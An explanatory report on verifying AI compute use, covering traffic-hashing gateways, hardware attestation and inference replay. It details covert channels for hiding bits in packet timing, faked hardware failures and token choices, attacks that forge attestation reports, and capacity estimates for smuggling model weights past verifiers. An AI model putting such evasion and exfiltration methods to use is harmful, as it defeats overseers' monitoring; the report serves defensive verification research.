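Cankaya and colleagues do not expect to block all hidden communication, so they try to make the remaining channels too slow to be worth using for most purposes. By far the largest is information hidden in the model's answers, which the gateway passes on unchanged. Two others, timing and faked failures, arise in the gateway itself.

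Buffering alone does not eliminate the timing channel. With a 10-millisecond buffer on a link of 100 gigabits per second, up to about 625,000 small packets fit into each release. The number of packets in a release can then convey up to 19 bits, or about 1,900 bits per second. The order of the packets is a bigger problem. The prover controls all the connections that leave the cluster, so it also controls how their packets interleave, and this channel could have a very high capacity.

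The proposed remedy is to make the outgoing pattern the same whatever the prover does. Each connection sends a fixed number of packets in each release, and the warden puts the connections in a fixed order. Then only the opening and closing of connections can convey anything. This should reduce the capacity substantially, according to the paper, which gives no figure for what is left.

They also do not estimate the remedy's overhead. A connection with no data to send would presumably have to send filler. *NetShaper* (2024) presents a working system, tested on video streaming and a web service, that disguises packet sizes and timing from eavesdroppers. Its operator can choose between stronger privacy and lower bandwidth use and delay. A gateway's operator would face the same choice, but the sender may also be trying to defeat the gateway.

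The other channel is hardware failure. When hardware fails, a customer may receive only part of an answer. A prover could fake such a failure and use the point at which the answer stops to convey information. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate of how much on Meta's training of Llama 3, in which 16,384 GPUs had 419 interruptions over 54 days, or about one per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 failures a day. If an answer can be up to 8,000 tokens long, each stopping point conveys at most 13 bits. The total is about 1,250 bits a day, which Cankaya and colleagues round to 1 kilobit.

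At 1 kilobit a day, it would take about 22 million years to get a one-terabyte model out of the cluster, but only two days to get out a 2,048-bit encryption key. The channel is therefore too slow for stealing a model, but it can still carry a short secret or the answer to a yes-or-no question.

The estimate is rough. It uses a failure rate from training because the paper reports no equivalent data for inference. It also counts only the signal carried by where an answer stops. A prover could choose which answer to interrupt as well, which might raise the capacity a few times over. The paper proposes that the verifier look for suspicious failure rates in the traffic that the gateway has hashed. If that is not enough, the warden could add fake failures that outsiders can't tell from real ones. This would make the prover's signals hard to read, but it would cut off some customers when nothing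 had failed.

In a research note, Cankaya separately guesses a rate of about 100 bits per second for the outside links of a 100,000-GPU cluster with restrictions on all of this traffic. That is roughly a megabyte a day, thousands of times as much as the faked failures alone. Cankaya calls such numbers "informed guesses at best" and considers this rate the most important unknown in deciding whether taps on the outside links are enough on their own.

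### Taps in stock exchanges

Stock exchanges already record their traffic in a similar way. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, needed to know the exact sequence in which orders arrived, because traders compete over tiny fractions of a second. WatersTechnology's *Deutsche Borse Taps Metamako for Network Monitoring, Timestamps* (2018) reported that it had decided to install 60 tapping devices from the manufacturer Metamako. According to a 2020 case study by Arista, which now sells the devices, the installation took six months, and the devices capture every packet and record its time to within a nanosecond. Arista has an interest in praising its own product, but the exchange confirmed the scale of the system in its own slides, reporting that it captured more than 260 order lines individually (Deutsche Börse, 2019).

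The devices contain FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits the buyer can configure after manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues want FPGAs in the gateway too, because these chips can process data as fast as it arrives and a saboteur in the chip factory can't know what circuit the chip will contain. They calculate that hashing 410 gigabits per second would use about 13% of a mid-range FPGA that costs around $4,000.

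But the exchange has an easier job than a verifier of AI clusters. It chose the devices, owns the network and is allowed to read the traffic. Its traders may want to hide their activity from regulators, but no one suspects the exchange itself of hiding messages in its packet headers. A German FPGA-based network card is also approved for classified government and NATO networks, and there too a single side decides whether to trust the device. These precedents make it very likely that a gateway could capture and hash all the traffic, but they provide no evidence that two rivals could both trust the same one.

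### What it would cost

The research note by Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs answering requests at full capacity would send out less than one gigabit per second, and that a data centre with 200,000 GPUs would send out about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya then multiplies this by 100 to allow for traffic other than the model's answers. Handling that much traffic would take about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of this size, cost about $9.3 billion, so the parts would add about 0.01% to the cost.

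Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the parts are cheap. But the estimate leaves out design, installation, and the guards and inspections needed to keep the prover from bypassing the gateway. Its allowance for other traffic is so large because Cankaya had no data on what travels over the outside links of an AI data centre. Breakdowns could cost more than the parts. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs earns about $100,000 a day, and it earns nothing while its only link is down, so the gateway would need spare hardware that can take over.

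### What has been built

Xing and colleagues built the closest existing thing to the gateway's warden by programming a commercial network switch. The switch rewrote packet headers at nearly the full 100 gigabits per second per port, added between 3 and 101 nanoseconds of delay, and could track 200,000 connections. In their tests, an attacker who controlled a server tried to leak a 2,048-bit key. The warden eliminated the channels in the packet identifier, the sequence numbers and the acknowledgements. It reduced the channel in the field that tells the sender how much data the receiver can accept from 16 bits per packet to 2. When the attacker sent signals through the timing of packets, an accomplice got about 50% of the bits right, which is no better than guessing.

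These results are strong evidence that header rewriting works at the necessary speed, but weaker evidence that re-timing does. Xing and colleagues delayed only connections with suspicious timing, to avoid slowing honest traffic, whereas the gateway would have to delay every packet. The part of their system that delayed packets could handle only 4.5 gigabits per second. They blamed a software library for this limit and expected a different connection between the switch and its server to be much faster.

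A warden may have to treat all traffic alike. Li and Song (2026), in *Evaluating and mitigating network covert channels in diverse traffic contexts*, found that existing methods for detecting hidden messages do not work reliably across applications, and that some raise many false alarms. A warden that acts only on suspicion would therefore miss some messages and disrupt honest users. Treating all traffic alike avoids that problem but needs much faster buffering than Xing and colleagues achieved.

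A more basic difference from the gateway is that they assume everyone trusts their warden. The gateway adds the splitters, the coin flips and the mutual checking, and no one has yet tested these together in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues have run a software simulation in Python at about 39 megabits per second. The 100,000-GPU cluster in their example would send out data roughly 8,000 times as fast. They point out that a Python simulation is a poor guide to the speed of a finished product, and that Google already processes 37 gigabits per second of network traffic in software on a single server.

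In the more recent working draft, Cankaya notes that nobody has yet built an active warden with its logic wired directly into an FPGA, though an agreement between rival states would probably require one. The draft also lists how to install the taps securely and how to supply them with power as unsolved problems. Cankaya and colleagues propose a small first demonstration with one server that runs a model, one FPGA-based gateway and one server that checks the records. They think a few engineers could develop it in a few months.

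## Can the computing hardware attest to its own work?

A gateway's hashes can confirm which bytes left a cluster, but not which program produced them. The chips inside the cluster could help with that, because recent server processors from AMD and Intel and some NVIDIA GPUs can sign a statement that identifies the software loaded on them. Cloud companies already sell this feature to customers who want to rent a computer without letting its owner read their data.

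The feature depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is usually a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one server can run several of them under a control program called the hypervisor. Normally, whoever controls the hypervisor can read everything in the virtual machines. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory with a key that no software can reach, so whoever controls the hypervisor can read only ciphertext. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), a TEE separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. In compute verification, the prover runs the chip and the vendor secures it, so the verifier relies on the vendor instead of the prover.

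### From the factory to the signed report

Attestation starts in the factory, where the vendor fuses a secret into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from the secret, and the vendor issues a certificate confirming that this key belongs to a genuine chip. A chain of further certificates connects that one to a root key, whose public half the vendor publishes.

When the machine starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software before running it and combines the hash with a running value called the measurement. This is known as measured boot. If M is the measurement so far, C the next piece of software and H the hash function, the new measurement is

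M′ = H(M, H(C))

Software that loads later can add to the measurement but can't reset it. A machine that loads an altered component at any stage therefore ends up with a different measurement, even if everything it loads afterwards is genuine.

The verifier then sends a nonce, which is a new random number. The chip returns a signed report containing the measurement, its firmware versions and the nonce. Because the nonce is new, the prover can't reuse an old report from when the machine was running something else. The firmware versions let the verifier reject a machine whose firmware has known security holes.

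After checking the signature and the certificates, the verifier still has to interpret the measurement, which is only a string of bits. This requires the software's source code and a reproducible build, a procedure that turns the source code into exactly the same program on any computer. The verifier can then build the program, calculate the expected measurement and compare it with the reported one. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that fully reproducible builds are not yet standard. Developers often use a build service such as GitHub Actions to certify where a program came from, so the verifier must also trust that service.

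### The GPU's report

The processor's report does not cover the GPU, a separate device that does nearly all of a model's calculations. NVIDIA's H100 therefore has its own chip identity, certificates and firmware report. Gloria Z describes how Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, combines the two reports. The first program to run in the confidential virtual machine fetches the GPU's report and adds the outcome to the report the processor signs. The processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

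Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to get a request to such a GPU. The GPU can hold the only decryption key, so the processor passes on data it can't read and needs no TEE of its own. Or a TEE on the processor can decrypt the request and encrypt it again for the GPU. A verifier who wants a readable record of each exchange would probably prefer the second, because a program on the processor can then see the request and the answer.

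The paper treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves the links between accelerators out of scope. But frontier models are too large for one TEE. If a model is spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, the verifier needs eight processor reports, 64 GPU reports, and evidence that these machines exchange data only with one another. Somebody also has to protect the cables and switches that connect the machines.

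Attested network cards might help with the links. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) notes that some network chips can already prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. In principle, such a card could also sign hashes of the traffic passing through it. It would then perform much of the gateway's function without extra devices, but both parties would have to trust the card's maker, which the gateway's design avoids.

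### One exchange through the chain

Suppose again that a developer claims that model A answered a request at noon on 3 March, this time on servers with these protections. Inside the confidential virtual machine, the developer runs a small software gateway through which every request reaches the model. When the gateway starts, it creates a pair of keys and keeps the private key in the encrypted memory. The exchange then goes through six steps, each of which can fail.

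1. The customer's app sends a nonce. The software gateway requests a report from the processor and has it include the nonce and a hash of the gateway's public key. This ties the key to the measured program. If the app skips the nonce, the server can send an old report.
2. The app checks the certificates of the processor and the GPU. The check is worthless if somebody has extracted a genuine chip's key, or if the vendor has certified a key that belongs to no real chip.
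3. The app compares the measurement with the published software. The danger here is anything that the measurement leaves out, such as a setting that turns off the log. The security company Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service, and Gloria Z reports that the audit put heavy emphasis on gaps of this kind.
4. The app encrypts the request and sends it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research in which an attacker could divert this connection to a compromised machine after the app had checked a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none of them prevented the diversion. WhatsApp's service is among those affected.
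5. The software gateway passes the request to the model, whose weights it hashed while loading them. If it took the hash too early, and a later step rounded the weights to save memory, the hash does not identify the numbers that produced the answer.
6. The software gateway returns the answer with a receipt, a signed note that contains hashes of the request, the answer and the weights, along with the settings, a session number and a counter. An attacker who took over the operating system after launch could get a false receipt signed.

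If all six steps work, the receipt binds the answer to one session, one program and one model. It does not show that the exchange took place at noon, because a virtual machine normally gets the time from its host, and the prover runs the host. A timestamp from the physical gateway would be better evidence of the time.

The receipt also can't show that the program does what its developer intended. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, states, "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Someone still has to check the source code for mistakes.

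### What happened after launch

A developer without receipts could offer only the report from launch, which may be weeks old. Since then, an intruder could have swapped a program or changed a configuration file without affecting the measurement.

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model on their own data and send the resulting updates to a central party that combines them. If one organisation has promised to remove personal information from its data but skips this step in one round, its launch report looks the same as if it had kept the promise.

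Hardware can attest to its own work by signing a record of each operation during training. Each record contains hashes of the input data, the code that ran and the output data. Because the output of one operation is the input of another, the records form a graph that an auditor can follow from the original datasets to the finished model. For example, the record of training step 41,200 would contain hashes of the weights left by step 41,199, the batch, the update code and the new weights.

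In experiments by Guo and colleagues, hardware attestation reduced training throughput by less than 12%. Gloria Z says that zero-knowledge proofs, which can establish which model produced an answer without relying on a trusted chip, slow inference by several orders of magnitude. The 12% figure is encouraging, but it comes from federated learning, and a frontier training run would need signed records from thousands of tightly connected GPUs. Guo and colleagues also had to build a somewhat less secure variant of their design, because the full version requires changes to the vendors' proprietary technology.

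Signed records may be incomplete. The counter in each receipt lets an outsider notice a missing receipt, but the host can shut down the virtual machine and start a fresh copy with an empty log. Someone other than the prover therefore has to keep the latest entry.

The prover can also do undeclared work alongside the attested work. Gloria Z points out that the hypervisor could start a second confidential virtual machine that runs a different model, and the first could not detect it. She considers a data centre of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations per second, that diverts 1% of its capacity. In roughly 100 days, the diverted GPUs would perform 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, even if every report from the declared machines were true.

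Aarne would extend attestation to the entire data centre. The operator would combine reports from processors, GPUs and network chips with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. Aarne says most of the parts exist in some form but lack common standards, so a regulator can't easily require them.

### Services and evaluations

Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil already run confidential-inference services, which are meant to show customers that the company itself can't read their messages. The customer's app checks an attestation report before it sends anything. Gloria Z argues that an auditor could use the same procedure. If the attested software also had to run safety filters and log how much computing each request used, the auditor could confirm that these rules were in force without seeing anyone's conversations.

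The same equipment can keep a model's weights secret. The model's owner supplies the decryption key only after checking the report, so a cloud company can host the model without getting a readable copy of the weights. This could make verification more acceptable to developers, who might otherwise have to show their weights to an inspector.

An attestable evaluation applies the idea to safety tests. The developer loads a model into a TEE, and the evaluator loads a secret test. A program inside the TEE runs the test and signs the score with hashes of the model and the test. If receipts from the public service later contain the same model hash, customers have evidence that they are using the tested model. According to Gloria Z, research on TEE-based verification has shown promise with small models running on the processor, but nobody has tried it with frontier models in production. She expects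 some loss of performance in production because developers have designed their inference software for speed.

### When the prover has the machine

Vendors designed these protections for customers who distrust a cloud company's software but trust the physical security of its data centre. *AMD SEV-SNP* explicitly treats the hypervisor's operator as untrusted and the machine's physical host as trusted, although the two are usually the same company. A verifier who relies on a report from the prover's own data centre is therefore trusting the prover not to tamper with the hardware.

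In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated such tampering with an attack called TEE.fail. SecurityWeek reported that it extracted secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's systems. The stolen keys also undermined NVIDIA's GPU protection, allowing an attacker to run AI workloads outside any TEE. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a demonstration in which a forged report with nonsensical measurements passed at Intel's highest trust level.

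*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) followed in September 2026 with a device whose parts cost $159. An attacker needs brief physical access once to install it and can do the rest in software. On Intel's system, the researchers made their own virtual machine pass attestation as though it were running someone else's trusted software. With Intel's default settings, they could also read the memory of another customer's virtual machine. The device can also interfere with AMD's confidential virtual machines.

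The vendors have mostly replied that they are not responsible for defending against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, restates the company's position that attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations on the same grounds. AMD has made at least one exception, releasing updates in December 2025 for a different physical attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes these updates as an extra layer of defence.

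A hardware fix looks unlikely for now. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that vendors would have to change the part of the processor that encrypts memory. An older Intel design for consumer machines resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow. AMD is adding tamper resistance to some chips (Amir, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, 2026), but these appear to belong to its Versal line, not the server processors that run confidential virtual machines.

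Some attacks use only software and need no physical access to the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server chips. A verifier should be able to use the firmware version in a report to check that a machine has the latest fixes, but an attacker with this secret could run old firmware and sign a report that lists the latest version. *Mior* (2026), another such attack on AMD's system, lets a malicious hypervisor read protected memory or forge valid reports, and in compute verification the prover controls the hypervisor.

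According to *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025), the guarantees from Intel, AMD and Arm also exclude what an observer can infer from a program's use of memory pages and the processor's cache. The vendors leave software developers to prevent such leaks. In one test, a program inside a confidential virtual machine passed data to a colluding hypervisor at 497 kilobits per second, or about 5 gigabytes a day. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights from a TEE.

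Guo and colleagues observe that existing TEEs keep attestation keys in protected memory, so an attacker who can read that memory can forge reports as well as steal secrets. They propose an "exclave", an environment that keeps no secrets in software and leaves the signing keys entirely to the hardware. The prover could then read everything inside without being able to forge a record. This would remove that weakness, but the attackers in *DDRop* did not need to steal a key, because they changed the measurement and the system signed the altered version.

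The usual defence against physical attacks is to guard the machines. *TEE Anchor* notes that a machine in a closely guarded data centre is much harder to tamper with. This helps against thieves and rogue technicians, but not against the data centre's owner, who controls the guards. To detect tampering by the owner, the verifier would need its own inspectors, seals or cameras on site, which would remove much of the convenience of remote attestation.

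Despite this record, Gloria Z thinks the many security flaws can be fixed, and she expects the commercial market for private AI to pay for much of the work. That seems right for software flaws, which customers care about and vendors can often patch. It is less convincing for physical attacks, and she concedes that a company gains little from making its product resist extreme adversaries.

### Trusting the vendor

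Even if nobody could open the chip, anyone with the vendor's certification keys, including the vendor itself, could produce valid reports for any software without owning a chip. A government that could compel the vendor or steal its keys could do the same. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all headquartered in the United States, and Gloria Z thinks that parties to a treaty would probably refuse to rely only on vendors from one country.

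The verifier can't confirm that a chip is trustworthy by inspecting it. Vendors keep their designs and manufacturing largely secret, and even a published design would not prove that the factory followed it. An inspector might also miss tampering, since the malicious chips mentioned earlier differ from normal ones only in the chemical treatment of the silicon. Gloria Z calls hardware auditability the biggest problem with using TEEs for governance. She finds some hope in projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for security chips, some of which are already used in commercial products.

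Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would replace the vendor's security features with ones that several countries could accept. Each AI chip would have a separate "guarantee processor" beside it that produces verifiable claims about what the chip has done and can restrict what it does next. A secure enclosure would protect both, and the device would disable itself if someone tampered with it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rivals might come to trust such a device.

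Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs would be secure enough. Countries could instead design the parts together and justify every choice to one another, which would make a hidden weakness harder to insert. If countries can't cooperate that closely, each of two blocs could supply its own guarantee processor, built to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two outputs differed. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

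The factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose on-site inspectors who would test about one in every thousand finished devices, in some cases by imaging the chip in detail. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was sampled. But they note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and a single device would have a 0.1% chance of being sampled. The scheme is therefore much better at preventing a large secret training run than at protecting a model from theft.

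### Who could rely on it

Attestation works best when the prover does not physically control the machines. Suppose a small AI company rents servers from a large cloud provider and wants to show customers which model it is serving them. The company would need the provider's help to forge a report with a physical attack, and the provider would risk its reputation for very little gain. For ordinary commercial claims, up-to-date TEEs with published software are probably adequate, as long as someone fixes the diversion problem.

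A regulator checking a domestic developer could also rely on reports from rented servers, at least as evidence to combine with other checks. If the developer owns its data centres, the regulator should want inspections as well. It should be even more cautious about a company such as Google, which designs its own AI chips, because the company would be both the prover and one of the vendors.

Today's hardware is inadequate for verification between rival states, whichever one is the verifier. A Chinese verifier that receives a report from an American cluster has to consider that the American government could have obtained the vendor's keys. An American verifier checking a Chinese cluster has less reason to worry about the keys, but the Chinese prover has the machines and could tamper with them. The prover might also fear that the American chips contain a backdoor. Reports could still be useful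 as additional evidence that is easy to collect, because a prover who forges one would also have to produce records that pass a replay on machines it does not control.

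## How is a recorded inference exchange checked?

A verifier who does not want to rely on attested hardware has to replay the exchange by running the declared model again and checking whether it gives the recorded answer. AI software often gives slightly different answers to the same request, even when everyone is honest. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some differences, and a dishonest prover can hide messages in them. A cryptographic proof could replace the replay, but it is very slow. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a single proved run of a model with 70 billion weights took about 14 hours.

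### Running the model again

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks a token at random, usually favouring those with high logits. A setting called the temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. The software derives its random numbers from a starting number, the seed, so the same logits and seed always give the same token.

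vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, makes the choice with a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. It uses the seed to generate a random number g_i for each token i, and picks the token with the largest total

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. Suppose the temperature is 1, "glad" has a logit of 2.00 and a random number of 0.30, and "happy" has a logit of 1.50 and a random number of 0.79. The totals are 2.30 and 2.29, so the model writes "glad". A verifier who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers and should also get "glad", unless its logits are slightly different.

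The verifier feeds the recorded answer into the model and calculates the logits for all positions in a single pass. At each position, it then works out which token the seed would have selected, given the recorded text up to that point. Generating the whole answer again would be a poor test, because the two answers would diverge after one different token. It would also be slower. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a model processes existing text three to ten times as fast as it generates new text.

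The prover must not be able to choose the seed, because it might then try thousands of seeds until one produced an answer containing its hidden message, and the replay would still match perfectly. Rinberg and colleagues assume that a trusted source generates the seed, ties it to the request and limits the number of retries. The gateway's coin-flip protocol could presumably serve as this source.

### Why honest reruns differ

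Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00 and four copies of 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, the first addition gives 1.004, which it rounds back to 1.00, and the same happens with the other three. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.016, then 1.016, which it rounds to 1.02. If the sum is one token's score and another token's score is 1.01, the other token scores higher only with the first order.

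A GPU splits long sums among many units that work in parallel. The order of the additions depends partly on the chip's circuits and partly on the kernel, the small program that carries out one operation. Inference software chooses kernels to suit the shape of the data, which depends on the batch size (the number of requests the GPU is processing together). A customer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

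Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, stresses that none of this is random. Anyone who knows the chip, the kernels and the batch size can repeat the additions in the same order. The exception is a kernel that uses atomic additions, in which many units add their results to the same place in memory in whatever order they finish. That order depends on things like memory traffic and the chip's temperature, which nobody can recreate afterwards.

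An outside observer can't tell the two kinds of variation apart. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero, where the seed plays no part, and produced 80 different answers. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. For about 95% of the partial answers that appeared, every run that had reached the same partial answer continued with the same token. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%, which suggests that most of the variation came from the way OpenAI's servers handle many customers at once. But runs on researchers' own machines can also differ. In *Seal, Then Sample*, four of 20 repeated GPU runs differed from the first.

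### Scoring the differences

Since a verifier can't treat every mismatch as cheating, Karvonen and colleagues measure how large each mismatch is. Their score, Token-DiFR, is the total of the token the verifier would have picked minus the total of the recorded token. If the tokens match, the score is zero. If the record in the example contains "happy" instead of "glad", the score is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains a token with a total of −1.50, the score is 3.80, and rounding is a much less likely explanation. The verifier caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with the average from runs it knows to be honest.

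Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, using 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens of output each. The honest runs varied the GPUs and how the work was divided between them. Each dishonest run changed one thing. Some stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, which would save a provider money. Others stored the model's working memory of the conversation (its cache) in 8 bits, raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or used the wrong seed.

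The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check. Each figure is the probability that a batch of tokens from a dishonest run gets a higher score than a batch from an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
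| 300 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

These figures slightly overstate the verifier's performance, because they include thresholds at which it would accuse many honest provers. If the verifier may flag at most 1% of honest batches, the figure for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens drops from 0.999 to 0.977, and the figure for the 8-bit cache drops from 0.922 to 0.587. A single 300-token answer is therefore often too short to reveal a subtle change, so the verifier has to pool many answers.

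The check needs so many tokens because most of them would almost certainly be the same whatever the prover does. Even with the wrong seed, between 76% and 85% of the tokens matched the replay. With 4-bit weights, 92% or 93% matched, compared with at least 95% in the honest runs.

The verifier does better if it uses the same GPUs and software as the prover. Karvonen and colleagues could then detect even the small change in temperature within a few thousand tokens. When they ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's software instead of vLLM, the scores were about as high as with the 8-bit cache, and they left those runs out of the honest group for their main results. A prover and a verifier would have to agree on which setups count as honest before the first audit.

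A simpler test ignores the seed and measures how surprising the recorded answer is under the model. Karvonen and colleagues fooled this test easily. A model with 4-bit weights normally produces slightly more surprising text, so they lowered its temperature until its average surprise matched the honest model's. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit model because the individual tokens were wrong for the seed.

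For a second kind of evidence, Activation-DiFR, the provider saves a compressed sample of the numbers inside the model while it generates text. In tests, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights almost every time. But a provider could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it afterwards and save genuine numbers. The test shows that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, so it cannot detect hidden messages.

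### What a mismatch means

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies selling access to Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero so they did not need the companies' seeds, and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, which is what it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their deviation.

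A high score is therefore evidence that the provider ran something other than what the verifier ran. It does not show whether the provider cheated, made a mistake or had a different idea of the correct set-up. In an audit, the prover would have declared its template and software in advance, which rules out some innocent explanations, but bugs remain a real possibility. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that prevented the most likely tokens from being chosen and went unnoticed for weeks.

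A provider could get a low score by serving the proper model at temperature zero, where customers can check it, and still serve a cheaper one at other temperatures. Audits of ordinary traffic avoid this problem but need the provider's seeds. Neither Karvonen and colleagues nor Rinberg and colleagues tested speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up inference in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. They expect replay to work if the provider records how it arrived at each token, but speculative decoding has many versions, and each may need its own checking program.

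### What a prover can hide in its answers

Suppose rounding could have made either "glad" or "happy" the selected token, and the verifier accepts both. A prover can write "glad" to send a 0 and "happy" to send a 1. With four acceptable tokens, it can send two bits, and with only one it can send none. The customer still gets a good answer, and an accomplice who knows the code can read the message.

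Rinberg and colleagues studied this problem for the case where an attacker has taken over a company's inference server and wants to smuggle out the model's weights. In compute verification, the attacker is the prover, which might want to smuggle out a model it has trained in secret. The prover is in a better position than an attacker stealing weights, since it already has a copy of the declared model outside the cluster and can use it to work out which tokens were acceptable at each point.

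The verifier built by Rinberg and colleagues estimates the probability that rounding could have made the recorded token win, given the seed. If the probability is high enough, the verifier labels the token safe. If not, it checks how highly the model ranked the token before the random numbers were applied. It labels a token near the top, for instance in the first eight, suspicious and any other token dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues added the ranking check because about 0.1% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's honestly generated tokens got the worst possible score on the first test.

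They then calculated the most a smuggler could send. The number of bits a safe token can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens that would have been safe in that position. They count 3 bits for a suspicious token, since there are eight to choose from, and about 17 bits for a dangerous one, which could be anything in the vocabulary. They tested four models with roughly 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, using up to 500 tokens of output for each prompt. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the limit was slightly under 0.1 bits per token, less than 0.5% of the 17-bit maximum.

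The paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of honest tokens the verifier would flag at this setting. The abstract puts this false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but the list of contributions gives 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower. The plots show the rate in percent, so the lower figure is probably intended, and Cankaya and colleagues also read it that way. At a rate of 0.01% per token, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token, compared with more than 99% at a rate of 1%.

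### Forty megabits a second

In their paper on the gateway, Cankaya and colleagues work out what 0.1 bits per token would mean for a large cluster. If 200,000 GPUs each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the cluster produces 400 million tokens a second, and

400,000,000 tokens × 0.1 bits = 40 megabits per second

A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits, so leaking it would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. By comparison, the faked hardware failures described earlier would leak about one kilobit a day.

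Rinberg and colleagues give a much more reassuring figure for the same limit. They write that their method slows a thief by a factor of more than 200, so stealing a one-terabyte model takes over 200 days instead of about one. The difference comes from the size of the cluster. They assume traffic of "1000Gb" a day. Taken literally, that means gigabits, and a terabyte would take eight days even without any checks. The one-day figure is correct only if they mean 1,000 gigabytes, which would match the one terabyte of text a day they assume elsewhere in the paper.

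The cluster that Cankaya and colleagues describe produces far more text. If every token could carry the full 17 bits, the cluster could send out about 74 terabytes a day, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in about 20 minutes. A 200-fold slowdown would extend that to a little under three days. The two papers agree about how well replay works, but a 200-fold slowdown is not enough for a cluster of this size.

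Forty megabits per second is a worst case. It assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity, that the prover uses every answer to smuggle data, that its accomplices collect all of those answers, and that the code is as efficient as theory allows. Collecting every answer would be hard if most go to ordinary customers. Rinberg and colleagues think a skilled attacker could get close to their limit, and might also find unusual prompts with more acceptable tokens than the ones they tested. At 1% of the worst-case rate, a prover could still get a terabyte out in less than eight months.

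Keeping the seed secret from the accomplice would help. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 2% of tokens had more than one real option, usually two. This limits the leak to about 0.02 bits per token under a simplified model, if the server has too little time to search for convenient answers. The cluster could then leak about 8 megabits per second, and the terabyte would take 12 days, so a verifier would still want to catch the smuggler.

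### Watching for a patient smuggler

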